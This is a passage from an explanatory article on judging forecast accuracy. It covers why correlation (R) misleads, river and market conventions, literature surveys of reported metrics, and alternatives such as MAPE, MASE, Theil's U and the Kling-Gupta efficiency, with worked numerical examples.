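Bonavita and Geer also compared GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural model, with ECMWF's physical model from March 2024 to February 2025. GraphCast had a lower RMSE for the 500 hPa height in every region. It was also better when judged by the Information Error, matching the physical model's accuracy about 12 hours further ahead. For temperature near the ground, GraphCast again had the lower RMSE, but the physical model's Information Error was comparable or better. Bonavita and Geer attribute much of GraphCast's lead for this variable, in anomaly correlation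 as well as RMSE, to its weaker anomalies.

Their conclusion goes too far in treating Information Error as a measure of what a forecast can distinguish, a property that they say no later correction can improve. Information Error is based on $R\,s_o/s_t$, the slope of the solid line in a MATLAB regression plot, and multiplying the anomalies by a constant changes that slope.

Bonavita and Geer compare two ten-day forecasts over the northern hemisphere. The average of ECMWF's 51 ensemble forecasts, which start from slightly different conditions, has an anomaly correlation a little above 0.7, while the single unperturbed forecast has one of around 0.6. The unperturbed forecast contains more "information" (626 against 549, in the units of geopotential), so Bonavita and Geer credit it with the higher fundamental skill. However, if the average's anomalies were 14% larger, its information would also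 be 626, and its noise would be about 640, compared with about 830 for the unperturbed forecast. The average is therefore the more informative forecast, consistent with its higher anomaly correlation.

Information Error is therefore best read as a warning that a forecast has become too smooth to be a realistic simulation. To compare neural and physical models on extremes, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) instead converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. One reason it gives is that the anomaly correlation is inherently connected to squared error, which many neural models minimise in training.

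### Rivers and the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

The Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency measures a river model's skill relative to always predicting the mean flow, so it accounts for bias and scale. Nash and Sutcliffe proposed it in 1970. *HydroTuring* (2026) still lists it as one of the field's two standard scores, along with the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, spread and bias differently.

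In *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025) conclude that the efficiency's dominance comes more from tradition than from any proof that it is technically better. They describe how cheaper computing led to many river models and many ways to score them, until the field needed to agree on a few. In 1990 a committee recommended the efficiency and two other measures. One of the main developers of SWAT, a widely used river model, adopted only the efficiency, and it became the default. Three of them, Melsen, Puy and Saltelli (2024), had earlier analysed publications in *Lock-ins and path dependency in evaluation metrics used for hydrological models* and found that the efficiency does not appear in neighbouring fields.

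Legates and McCabe (1999), in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, objected that R and its square ignore constant and proportional errors and are too sensitive to a few extreme values. A model that tracks floods can have a high R even if it does badly for the rest of the year. Rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted order, is less sensitive to extremes but also ignores constant and proportional errors.

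Their main example is potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate from soil and plants if the supply were unlimited. They compared three formulas with measurements at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for each month from 1981 to 1983. The Thornthwaite formula uses little more than the monthly temperature. Jensen-Haise uses daily temperature and sunshine, and van Bavel adds wind, air pressure and humidity. All amounts are in millimetres per month.

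| | Observed | Thornthwaite | Jensen-Haise | van Bavel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94 | 93 | 100 | 99 |
| Standard deviation | 36 | 64 | 54 | 33 |
| RMSE | – | 40 | 25 | 14 |
| R | – | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | – | -0.30 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

Jensen-Haise and van Bavel have the same R, but Jensen-Haise has nearly twice the RMSE. Jensen-Haise overestimates the difference between summer and winter by about half, an error that does not affect R. Forecasting 94 mm every month would have been more accurate than using Thornthwaite, whose R of 0.81 would look respectable in many papers.

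The efficiency also has a weakness, because the annual mean is easy to beat when a variable has a strong seasonal cycle. Legates and McCabe therefore also scored the formulas against the average for each calendar month, using absolute errors. On this scale, even the van Bavel formula scored -0.05, slightly worse than the monthly averages.

That result overstates how poorly the formulas did, because the monthly averages came from the same three years as the test. Each observation therefore made up a third of its own forecast. If each month's forecast had been the average of the other two years, its errors would have been 1.5 times as large. The van Bavel formula would then have scored 0.30, and the other two formulas would still have had negative scores. Legates and McCabe also warned against applying the result beyond this data set.

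Their other example, a model of monthly runoff over 17 years in the East River basin in Colorado, has no bias or scale problem, because its mean and standard deviation were almost the same as those of the observations. Its R was 0.91 and its efficiency 0.82. When scored against the long-term average for each month, again with absolute errors, it got only 0.06, which was not statistically different from zero. Mountain rivers rise with the snowmelt every year, so the time of year predicts much of their flow. Gupta and colleagues make the same criticism of the efficiency for rivers fed by melting snow. Replacing R with the efficiency therefore does not solve the seasonal pooling problem.

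Legates and McCabe concluded that researchers should not use correlation-based measures to judge how well a model fits. They recommended reporting a score that compares the model with a sensible baseline, an error in the units of the variable, and the means and standard deviations of the observed and modelled series.

River modellers still disagree about the efficiency. Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, calls it the best available measure of whether a model is appropriate. Williams (2025) argues that both standard scores mix up a model's accuracy with the river's variability, and that modellers should drop them. Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Williams (2025)*, accept that these concerns are valid.

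Schaefli and Gupta (2007) point out that a correlation can be interpreted on its own, while a squared error needs a reference value. But R does not measure bias, and how much that matters depends on the application. They add that a 10% bias in river flow may be unacceptable in a study of climate change but matter less in real-time flood forecasting.

### Markets and the information coefficient

Investors call the correlation between predicted and realised returns the information coefficient, and they use it to judge both analysts and models. They typically calculate it across many shares for the same month, then average the monthly values over several years.

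The information coefficient is calculated from returns, so a network cannot score well by only copying yesterday's price. Such a network predicts a return of zero for every share, which leaves the coefficient undefined.

The case for correlation rests on how a portfolio earns money. Suppose an investor puts an amount $w_i = k\,(y_i-\bar y)$ into share $i$, where $y_i$ is its predicted return and $k$ sets the overall size of the bets. Shares with above-average predictions get positive amounts. Those with below-average predictions get negative amounts, which means that the investor borrows the shares and sells them (short selling). The amounts add up to zero, so the profit is

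$$\sum w_i t_i = k\sum (y_i-\bar y)(t_i-\bar t) = k\,n\,s_o s_t\,R$$

where $t_i$ is the realised return. The average prediction has dropped out, so a forecaster who is too optimistic about every share by the same amount loses nothing. The spread of the predictions, $s_o$, drops out as well once the investor chooses $k$ to suit the money available, since predictions twice as wide simply get a $k$ half as large. For a given number of shares and a given spread of returns, the profit is proportional to R.

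A correlation too low to be useful in a weather forecast can be profitable in the stock market. If an investor bets one dollar on the shares predicted to do well and one dollar against those predicted to do badly, and the predictions are roughly normally distributed, the profit is about $2.5\,s_t R$, where $s_t$ is the standard deviation of returns across shares. With an R of 0.05 and a monthly $s_t$ of 8%, the profit is 1% a month before costs, even though the predictions account for only 0.25% of the variance in returns ($R^2 = 0.0025$).

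A value this small is hard to distinguish from luck in a single month. Across 500 independent shares, the monthly information coefficient of a forecast with no skill has a standard deviation of about 0.045. In practice the standard deviation is larger because shares in the same industry move together. For an average over 60 independent months, it falls to about 0.006.

This argument no longer holds when an investor needs to know the size of a return as well as its rank. Trading costs are the simplest example. If R is 0.05 and returns have a standard deviation of 8%, a share whose prediction is one standard deviation above average should return only 0.4% more than the average share. If buying and later selling it costs 0.5%, the cost exceeds the expected gain. Predictions scaled up to put the same share 3% ahead would have the same R but would make the trade look profitable. Investors can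 shrink the predictions with a linear recalibration, but they must then rely on past data for the correction, as other forecasters do.

Doubling every prediction leaves the information coefficient unchanged, but it can lead an investor to borrow too much. An investor who borrows to hold $L$ times a portfolio with average return $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has a long-run growth rate of roughly $L\mu - L^2\sigma^2/2$, ignoring interest. This rate is highest when $L = \mu/\sigma^2$. If the forecast return is twice the true $\mu$, the investor will choose an $L$ twice that large, and the growth rate will fall to zero.

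The average prediction matters to anyone who can't bet on some shares against others. A pension fund that chooses between shares and bonds needs to know whether shares will rise, and so does a trader who buys and sells a single index. Suppose the trader's network predicts returns of 3%, 2% and 1% on three days, and the index falls by 1%, 2% and 3%. The correlation is exactly 1, but a trader who buys whenever the prediction is positive loses money every day.

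## Surveys of published studies: which measures they report and how they read R

Weather services and investors developed their own conventions for using correlation over decades. Most papers on neural network forecasting come from researchers who have no such convention and choose their measures paper by paper. Several reviewers have counted which measures these papers report, and R appears less often than one might expect from its use in MATLAB's regression plots.

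### Which measures researchers report

In *An Overview of Performance Measurement for Demand Forecasting*, Robus, Kőműves and Walter collected papers that use neural networks to forecast demand for things like electricity, tourism and retail goods. In early 2023 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2013 to 2022 with "forecasting", "demand" and "neural network" in the title. The search returned 281 results. They excluded 88, mostly bare citations and papers they couldn't obtain, and read the other 193.

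They recorded every measure in each paper and found 343 uses of 29 measures. The percentages they publish are shares of those uses, so MAPE, with 92 uses, appears as 26.8%. The average paper used 1.78 measures, so the share of papers that used MAPE is larger, at 48% if each paper counts once per measure.

For comparison, *Machine Learning in Stream/River Water Temperature Modeling* (Corona and Hogue, 2024) reviews 56 papers from 2000 to 2024 that used machine learning, often neural networks, to model stream and river temperatures. The table shows how many papers used each of the four most common measures, and what share of all papers in that field this represents.

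| Measure | Demand (193 papers) | Stream temperature (56 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 92 (48%) | – |
| RMSE | 80 (41%) | 45 (80%) |
| MSE | 51 (26%) | – |
| MAE | 46 (24%) | 18 (32%) |
| R² | 14 (7%) | 17 (30%) |
| MASE | 4 (2%) | – |
| Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | 1 (under 1%) | 25 (45%) |
| Correlation coefficient | about 2 (1%) | – |

Demand forecasting studies rarely report R. It appears twice on the list of 29 measures, under different names, but neither name is among the 15 measures that Robus and colleagues found more than once. Even if every R² in the sample were the square of R, fewer than one in ten papers would have used correlation in any form.

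The search would have missed a paper titled "Load prediction with an LSTM", even though it is about electricity demand. Robus and colleagues also excluded eight papers that did not explain their use of a measure, so their counts cover only papers that are clear about how they measured error.

More worryingly, only four papers used MASE, which scales a model's errors by those of a no-change forecast. Only one used the Diebold-Mariano significance test. Some of the other papers may have included persistence as a competing model, but a count of measures would not show this.

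Almost half of the papers, 91 of 193, relied on a single measure. Robus and colleagues argue that this can be sensible because a second measure is redundant if the same model scores best on both, and leaves the forecaster without a clear choice if different models do. This is good advice for a company that knows what its errors cost and needs to pick one model, but less useful for readers of a paper, who may have different costs and can learn something from a disagreement between measures.

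### R² in water research

Stream temperature papers report R² about four times as often as demand papers do. They also report the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which no paper in the sample used before 2011 and which is now more common than R². The efficiency has the same formula as the coefficient of determination, so reporting both it and R² adds information only if R² is the square of R.

The median R² and the median efficiency are both 0.93. The comparison is loose because the two medians come from overlapping but different sets of studies and mix training results with test results. Still, equal medians are what one would expect if most of these models had little bias and roughly the right spread, as networks trained to minimise squared error on a long record usually should.

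Seasons are probably a bigger problem for these scores than bias. A median RMSE of 1.35 degrees and an efficiency of 0.93 together imply that a typical stream's temperature has a standard deviation of about 5 degrees, most of which must come from the difference between summer and winter. A guess based on the date alone would already have an efficiency of 0.85 if its RMSE were about 2 degrees. Corona and Hogue describe a study of a Chinese river with a series of reservoirs in which the day of the year was the most influential input in all six models.

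The same review calls a 2007 network that estimated monthly temperatures for a creek in Türkiye "not very good" because its R² was about 0.78. Whether 0.78 is poor depends on how well a table of average temperatures for each month would have done, which a reader cannot work out from R² alone.

Groundwater research has a similar problem with persistence. *A systematic review of neural network applications for groundwater level prediction* (Afful, Boateng and colleagues, 2025) covers 187 studies and found that RMSE was the most common measure. But its introduction to the field cites R² as evidence of success, with values of 0.95 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.93 for two months ahead from a model that combines a neural network with fuzzy rules.

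Groundwater levels often change slowly, and Afful and colleagues conclude that past levels are essential inputs. If the correlation between a well's level in one month and the next is 0.975, the persistence forecast has an r squared and a coefficient of determination of 0.95. The model they cite may well be much better than a persistence forecast on its own wells, but its R² would look the same if it had only learnt to repeat the last reading.

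How researchers divide their data also affects what a reported R means. In *Methods used for the development of neural networks*, Maier, Jain and colleagues (2010) reviewed 210 journal papers on rivers from 1999 to 2007, most of them about flow. They found that researchers generally chose their inputs, data subsets and network structures in an ad hoc way. An R of 0.95 on test data is hard to interpret without knowing why the researchers chose those months for testing.

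Readers also rarely learn how uncertain the forecasts are. Cabaneros and Hughes, in *Methods used for handling and quantifying model uncertainty*, reviewed 128 papers from 2000 to 2022 on forecasting air pollution with neural networks. They found that researchers paid more attention to uncertainty in the inputs than in the outputs. Neither R nor RMSE shows how uncertain a forecast is, because each summarises past errors in a single number.

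### How authors and users misread R

Liu, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *Stock Prices Prediction using Deep Learning Models*, forecast the next day's value of six stock indices, including the S&P 500 and Japan's Nikkei 225. They judged the forecasts by MAPE, R and Theil's U. They give the correct formula for R but write that a large value "means that the forecast is close to the actual value". This does not follow, because R does not measure errors in bias or scale.

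Liu and colleagues are more careful in the rest of the paper than in that sentence. They trained only on data from before each test year, and they noticed that closeness to the actual prices did not always agree with their other signs of accuracy in individual cases. They set this aside because accuracy and R rose together when they averaged over the years. That is plausible for networks trained on the same prices with the same objective, but it does not show that R tracks accuracy in general.

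They also describe Theil's U as a measure of association, like R, but their formula measures error. It divides the RMSE by the combined size of the forecasts and the prices. For an index near 5,000, a forecast with an RMSE of 53 points, the RMSE of persistence in the S&P 500 experiment, has a U of about 0.005. A forecast with twice that error has a U of about 0.011. Both values look tiny, and none of the paper's three measures compares the forecasts with a no-change forecast.

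Liu and colleagues trained some networks to predict the price itself and others to predict its percentage change, which they then converted into a price. The second approach was more accurate, and they suggest that it adds prior knowledge to the model. That knowledge is largely the last price. If a network predicts zero change every day, its converted output is the persistence forecast, so at least part of the improvement may come from moving closer to persistence.

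John asked a help forum about outputs that lay far from the diagonal despite an R of about 0.88, and the reply he got was only partly right. Greg Heath correctly suggested that the 0.88 described how closely the points followed the fitted line, not the diagonal. But he then squared R to get 0.77, set this equal to one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the targets, and concluded that the model accounted for 77% of that variance. The two quantities are equal only if the outputs have no bias and the right spread, which John doubted. If his outputs were too low by one standard deviation of the targets, the correct figure would be −0.23 at best.

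Three weeks later Heath posted another explanation, which John accepted, defining R² as the variance of the outputs divided by the variance of the targets. The thread now contained three definitions of R², which can give very different values. For the temperature forecast that was always half the target plus 20, the squared correlation is 1, the ratio of variances is 0.25, and one minus the MSE divided by the variance of the targets is −20.4.

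These are individual cases, and nobody has counted how many papers contain a similar mistake. The surveys can show how often researchers report a measure, but little about how they interpret it. Researchers can report R in a table and rely on other measures, as Sitaula and Opitz did.

### Whether better measures would change the results

When a paper compares several networks on the same series, R and RMSE often rank them in the same order. They do so in the S&P 500 experiment, apart from ties caused by rounding. The networks were all trained to minimise squared error on the same data, so they had little bias and similar spreads, and differed mostly in scatter, which R measures.

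The choice of measure matters more when comparing forecasts from different kinds of model, as it did with Legates and McCabe's evapotranspiration formulas and with GraphCast and ECMWF's physical model.

*Machine learning and predictive models for water management* (Torres González, Ceballos Pérez and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 studies, in which the common measures were RMSE, MAE, R², the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency and the Kling-Gupta efficiency. The review counted the measures reported but did not recompute their values. Doing so would have been difficult because only three of the 18 studies shared both their code and their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training.

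Those 18 studies are probably not typical. Torres González and colleagues started from only 35 records for all of water management over 15 years, while Afful and colleagues found 452 articles on groundwater levels alone. But the difficulty also occurs in other fields. Makridakis and colleagues found it with a stock-price paper.

Adya and Collopy (1995), in *Does AI Research Aid Prediction?*, checked whether 70 studies of business forecasting and prediction, 51 of which used neural networks, had made fair comparisons. They required a comparison with a well-accepted model such as a naive extrapolation, a test on data that the researchers had not used to build the model, and more than 40 test forecasts. Faraway and Chatfield's 12 monthly forecasts of airline passengers would have been too few. None of these conditions concerns the error measure, so a study could meet all three and report only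 R.

Of the 51 neural network studies, 24 failed at least one condition. The other 27 made sound comparisons, but Adya and Collopy found problems with how the researchers had built or trained the network in 22 of them.

Adya and Collopy's main result is that 22 of the 70 studies were informative and that 20 of those supported the use of AI. They counted a study if a badly built network beat the competing methods, because a better network would presumably have done at least as well. If the badly built network lost, they left the study out, because its construction might have been at fault. This reasoning is fair for each study, but it removes most of the failures from the total. Of all 27 neural network studies with a sound comparison, 16 favoured the networks, or about 60%.

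The pair applied the same approach to neural networks alone in a 1998 review, *How effective are neural networks at forecasting and prediction?*, which covered 48 studies from 1988 to 1994. They counted 22 as informative, and 18 of those favoured networks. In half of the 22, the network was flawed but won anyway. The other 11 had both a sound comparison and a well-built network, and 7 of them favoured the network.

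## Error measures for forecasts of a single value

A study can meet all of Adya and Collopy's conditions and still report only R, so choosing an error measure is a separate decision. The table gives the main alternatives to R for two of the earlier temperature forecasts. Forecast A follows the pattern perfectly but is 11 to 15 degrees too warm, and forecast B is never more than a degree out. Some measures compare a forecast with persistence. Their values assume that it was 8 degrees on the day before the first forecast, so that persistence is 2 degrees out every day, and that persistence also had an average error of 2 degrees on the training data.

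| Measure | Perfect value | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Mean error (bias) | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| MAE | 0 | 13 | 0.8 |
| RMSE | 0 | 13.1 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0 | 99% | 6.3% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 0 | 65% | 6.3% |
| MASE | 0 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Theil's U | 0 | 6.5 | 0.45 |
| Skill against persistence | 1 | -41.75 | 0.80 |
| Concordance coefficient | 1 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Kling-Gupta efficiency | 1 | -0.05 | 0.93 |

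A does better only on R, and any other row would have shown that it is the worse forecast. The choice among the other measures matters more when all the forecasts look plausible.

### Errors in the units of the target

The mean error shows whether forecasts run high or low, but errors in opposite directions cancel, so it needs to be reported with a measure of error size, usually MAE or RMSE.

MAE weights every degree of error equally, while RMSE gives extra weight to large errors. Ten forecasts that each miss by 1 degree have an MAE and an RMSE of 1 degree. If nine forecasts are perfect and one misses by 10 degrees, the MAE is still 1 degree, but the RMSE is 3.16 degrees. A's MAE equals its mean error, so all of its errors are on the same side.

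Both measures are easy to interpret for a single series, but averaging them over series with different units or sizes causes problems. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, describe a claim that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in a forecasting competition with 1,001 series because it had the lowest RMSE. When Chris Chatfield re-examined the data, he found that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings.

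### Percentage errors

MAPE avoids the problem of units by dividing each error by its target:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|y_i-t_i|}{|t_i|}$$

Absolute percentage errors are popular in business. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists four surveys of organisations. The share using these errors was 9% in the 1982 survey and between 44% and 52% in the 1995, 2006 and 2007 surveys.

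MAPE is undefined if any target is zero, which often happens with a shop's daily sales of a product. A target near zero can also dominate the average. Robus and colleagues describe a proposal to leave out targets below one and unusually large percentage errors, but object that these observations are normal and that removing them distorts the sample.

MAPE also needs a scale with a true zero, which Celsius doesn't have. Converting forecast A and its targets to Fahrenheit lowers its MAPE from 99% to 42%, although the weather and the forecast are the same.

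MAPE also penalises high forecasts more than low ones. If forecasts and targets can't be negative, a forecast that is too low has an error of at most 100%, but the error of one that is too high has no limit. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman repeats an example from 1993. A forecast of 100 for a target of 150 has an error of 33%, while a forecast of 150 for a target of 100 has an error of 50%. Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler got the direction of this asymmetry wrong in their own paper. He thinks they were probably treating a forecast that is too high as a positive error, although their formula subtracted the forecast from the actual value.

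Symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, was meant to fix this by dividing by the average of output and target:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2\,|y_i-t_i|}{|y_i|+|t_i|}$$

Symmetric MAPE has a different asymmetry from MAPE. It gives a larger error to a forecast that is too low than to one that is too high by the same amount. For a target of 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an ordinary percentage error of 10%, but their symmetric errors are 10.5% and 9.5%. The denominator includes the forecast, so it grows when the forecast is too high, which is why A scores 65% on symmetric MAPE and 99% on MAPE.

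Researchers have also used several formulas under the name sMAPE. Two of them leave out absolute values in the denominator, so they give different results when some forecasts are negative, and one can even give a negative value for an absolute error. Hyndman could not reproduce the sMAPE results published for the 2000 M3 competition with any of the formulas.

Zeros are still a problem for the sMAPE. Kolassa (2026) points out in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that if the target is zero, any nonzero forecast has an error of 200%, so a forecast of 0.1 units scores as badly as a forecast of 1,000. If a product sells rarely enough, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is zero every day, which is useless for deciding how much to stock. Kolassa concludes that the measure is "either unnecessary or dangerous".

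### Errors relative to a no-change forecast

MASE divides by the typical change in the series instead of by its level. If the training values are $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE on the test data}}{\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=2}^{m}|x_j-x_{j-1}|}$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's MAE by the MAE of persistence on the training data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* after trying the existing measures on three ordinary series: one from the M3 competition, monthly returns on Disney shares, and monthly sales of a lubricant. The returns and the sales include exact zeros, the returns are sometimes negative, and the M3 series repeats the same value several times in a row. Of the measures they tabulated, only MASE could be used for all three series, because the others were infinite or undefined for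 at least one. MASE is infinite or undefined only if the training series never changes.

A MASE below 1 does not prove that a forecast beats persistence, because the denominator comes from the training period. If the series moves half as much in the test period as it did in training, persistence will have a MASE of about 0.5. The horizon matters too, because the denominator always uses one-step changes. On a random walk with normally distributed steps, the typical change over four steps is twice the typical change over one, so persistence four steps ahead has a MASE of about 2, as does the best possible forecast.

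Theil's U avoids this by using the errors of persistence on the test cases themselves:

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (y_i-t_i)^2}{\sum (t_{i-1}-t_i)^2}}$$

This is the one-step version. A value below 1 means the forecast has a lower RMSE than persistence. Forecasters often call the measure U2 because Theil's name is also used for a different measure, which Liu and colleagues applied to stock indices.

Armstrong and Collopy wanted something easier to explain, so they proposed the relative absolute error, which divides the absolute error of a forecast by that of persistence for the same case. If the forecast is 120, persistence gives 105 and the actual value is 115, the errors are 5 and 10, so the ratio is 0.5. The ratio becomes infinite when persistence is exactly right, so they limited values to between 0.01 and 10 before averaging. They also warned that ratios are a poor guide for managers, because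 cutting an error from 40 to 20 counts the same as cutting it from 10 to 5.

A skill score against persistence is $1-U^2$ if it uses squared errors. The general form, as Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives it, is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{A_f - A_r}{A_p - A_r}$$

where $A_f$, $A_r$ and $A_p$ are the scores of the forecast, the reference and a perfect forecast. Wheatcroft objects that perfection is usually out of reach, so the score understates how much of the *possible* improvement a forecaster has achieved. The constructed series with a correlation of 0.95 is an extreme case. The best possible forecast has a skill of only 0.025 against persistence.

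Skill scores are also biased in small samples. Wheatcroft considers two forecasts that are equally accurate in the long run, with independent, normally distributed errors. Their true relative skill is zero, but the expected score from a test of $n$ cases is $-2/(n-2)$. This bias is negligible for 1,000 cases, but it is -0.02 for 100 and -0.2 for a test of 12 months, like the airline forecasts for 1960. The difference between the two mean squared errors has no such bias, so it is sensible to report it when the test is short.

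### Measures that keep the correlation

Some researchers like having a number with a maximum of 1, and would rather repair R than drop it. Lawrence Lin proposed the concordance correlation coefficient in 1989 for checking whether two sets of measurements agree:

$$\text{CCC} = \frac{2R\,s_o s_t}{s_o^2+s_t^2+\text{bias}^2}$$

Using the decomposition of the MSE, this is the same as

$$\text{CCC} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}}{s_o^2+s_t^2+\text{bias}^2}$$

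The denominator is the average MSE from randomly shuffling the outputs among the cases. A's coefficient of 0.04 therefore means that its squared error is only 4% lower than if its forecasts were matched to days at random.

River modellers more often use the Kling-Gupta efficiency, which Gupta, Kling and colleagues introduced in 2009 along with their decomposition of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. It measures the distance from a perfect forecast in three directions:

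$$\text{KGE} = 1-\sqrt{(R-1)^2+\left(\frac{s_o}{s_t}-1\right)^2+\left(\frac{\bar y}{\bar t}-1\right)^2}$$

An efficiency of zero has no special meaning. Forecasting the average target every day gives $1-\sqrt 2$, or about -0.41, if the undefined R is set to 0. Forecast A scores well above that, at -0.05, even though its MSE is 21 times as large. The last term is a ratio of means, so the efficiency also depends on the units if they lack a true zero. A scores 0.35 in Fahrenheit and 0.50 in kelvin. The developers designed the measure for river flow, which has a true zero, so it is safer there.

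Both coefficients reflect errors in bias and scale, but like R they depend on how much the targets vary. For example, the calibrated temperature forecast was typically off by 2 degrees all year, while the standard deviation of temperature was 8 degrees over the year and 2.5 degrees in July. The last column shows the July forecast with its outputs stretched around their mean until they vary as much as the real temperatures.

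| | Whole year | July | July, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE (degrees) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| R | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coefficient of determination | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Concordance coefficient | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Kling-Gupta efficiency | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.60 |

The forecast has the same typical error in July as in the whole year, but every measure except RMSE is much worse in July. In the last column, stretching the outputs raises both coefficients even though it makes the forecast less accurate. For a given R and no bias, both coefficients are highest when the outputs vary as much as the targets, whereas the MSE is lowest when the outputs vary less. This favors using the coefficients for a flood model that has to produce realistic peaks, but not for choosing the forecast with the smallest errors.

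Another normalisation, from 2024, divides the MSE by the largest value it could have with the same means and standard deviations, which occurs when R is -1:

$$\text{MSE}^* = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{bias}^2+(s_o+s_t)^2}$$

The result runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst. A scores 0.91 and B 0.03. The measure is meant to compare forecasts for places with very different scales, such as rainfall at a wet station and a dry one, without past data as a reference. It does this, but the spread of the targets still affects the score. For example, the 2-degree forecast scores 0.02 over the year and 0.25 in July.

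### Which forecast each measure favours

The measures disagree for a more basic reason than scaling, because a forecast has to be one number even when the forecaster knows the probability of every outcome. For example, a shop might sell 1, 2, 3, 4 or 15 units of a product in a day, each with probability one in five.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the mean) | 5.10 | 4.0 | 142% |
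| 3 (the median) | 5.48 | 3.2 | 71% |
| 2 | 5.92 | 3.4 | 54% |

Squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, and absolute error is lowest when it is the median, the value with as many outcomes above it as below. Raising the forecast from the median, 3, to 4 brings it one unit closer to two of the outcomes (4 and 15) but one unit further from the other three. Percentage error is lowest for a still smaller forecast, because errors on days with small sales count for more. A shop that picked its forecasting method by MAPE could order 2 units a day of a product that sells 5 on average.

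Gneiting proves general versions of these results and shows in a simulation how misleading the wrong measure can be. The target is a volatile asset value whose expected level changes from day to day and averages 1 in the long run. One forecaster knows the process and forecasts the true expected value, another always forecasts 5, and a third always forecasts 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days, and its last row gives the best achievable result for each measure.

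| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error (1 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the process | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |
| Best for that measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The forecaster who always says 0.05 narrowly beats the expert on absolute error and easily on percentage error. The expert's knowledge isn't at fault. An expert who knew that absolute error would decide the matter would forecast the median, 0.455 times the expected value, and win with 0.86. For percentage error the best strategy is to forecast almost nothing every day, which guarantees an error of just about 100%. (The percentage errors are so large because the asset value is often extremely close to zero.)

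R can't help choose between these forecasts, because the expected value, 0.455 times the expected value and 2.366 times the expected value all have the same R. The last of these is the best forecast if the error is divided by the forecast instead of the target.

Gneiting draws a practical rule from this. Whoever requests a forecast should either announce the error measure beforehand or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median, and then use a measure that suits it. Squared error is not the only one that suits the mean. Under mild conditions, the suitable measures are those of the form

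$$S(y,t) = \phi(t)-\phi(y)-\phi'(y)\,(t-y)$$

where $\phi$ is a convex (upward-curving) function. Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives the squared error.

Researchers sometimes train a network to minimise MSE, which steers it towards the mean, and then rank it by MAPE, which does not favour the mean. MASE has a milder version of this problem because it is a rescaled MAE and so favours the median. If a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily sales are zero. The organisers of the M5 competition on Walmart sales wanted forecasts of average demand, so they scored the entries with a version of MASE that uses squared errors.

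### Comparisons of the measures

Armstrong and Collopy tested how reliable the measures are for ranking forecasting methods. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from a 1982 forecasting competition and divided each group into five subsamples. Within each subsample, they ranked 11 methods for the annual data or 13 for the quarterly data. A reliable measure should put the methods in a similar order in every subsample, so they calculated the rank correlation between the orders from each pair of subsamples.

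They also averaged the rankings from all six measures into a consensus ranking and checked how closely each measure's ranking agreed with it. In the table, "Percent Better" is the share of forecasts that beat persistence. The third column shows how many annual series each measure would need to match the statistical significance that Percent Better reached with 18 series.

| Measure | Reliability | Series needed | Agreement with consensus |
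|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.20 | 170 | 0.62 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 | 0.89 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 | 0.90 |
| Relative absolute error, geometric mean | 0.53 | 18 | 0.89 |
| Relative absolute error, median | 0.58 | 19 | 0.88 |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 18 | 0.69 |

With only 18 annual series, the choice of measure could reverse the result. The correlation between the rankings by RMSE and by the median relative error was -0.31, compared with 0.79 for all 90 series. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that RMSE is inappropriate for comparing accuracy across series. They recommended the geometric mean of the relative error for tuning a model. For choosing between methods, they recommended the median relative error, or the median percentage error if there are many series.

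The consensus column makes every measure look slightly better than it is, because each one helped to form the consensus. RMSE's poor result comes from pooling series whose values differ greatly in size, so it isn't a reason to avoid RMSE when comparing two networks on one river or one share index. Percent Better is the most reliable measure, but it ignores the size of the errors, so it can't distinguish a narrow win from a large one. Armstrong and Collopy thought RMSE was more useful than the other measures for making decisions, because it describes the size of the error.

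*Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, a set of 32 principles for forecasters, takes a harder line and advises against both R-square and mean squared error.

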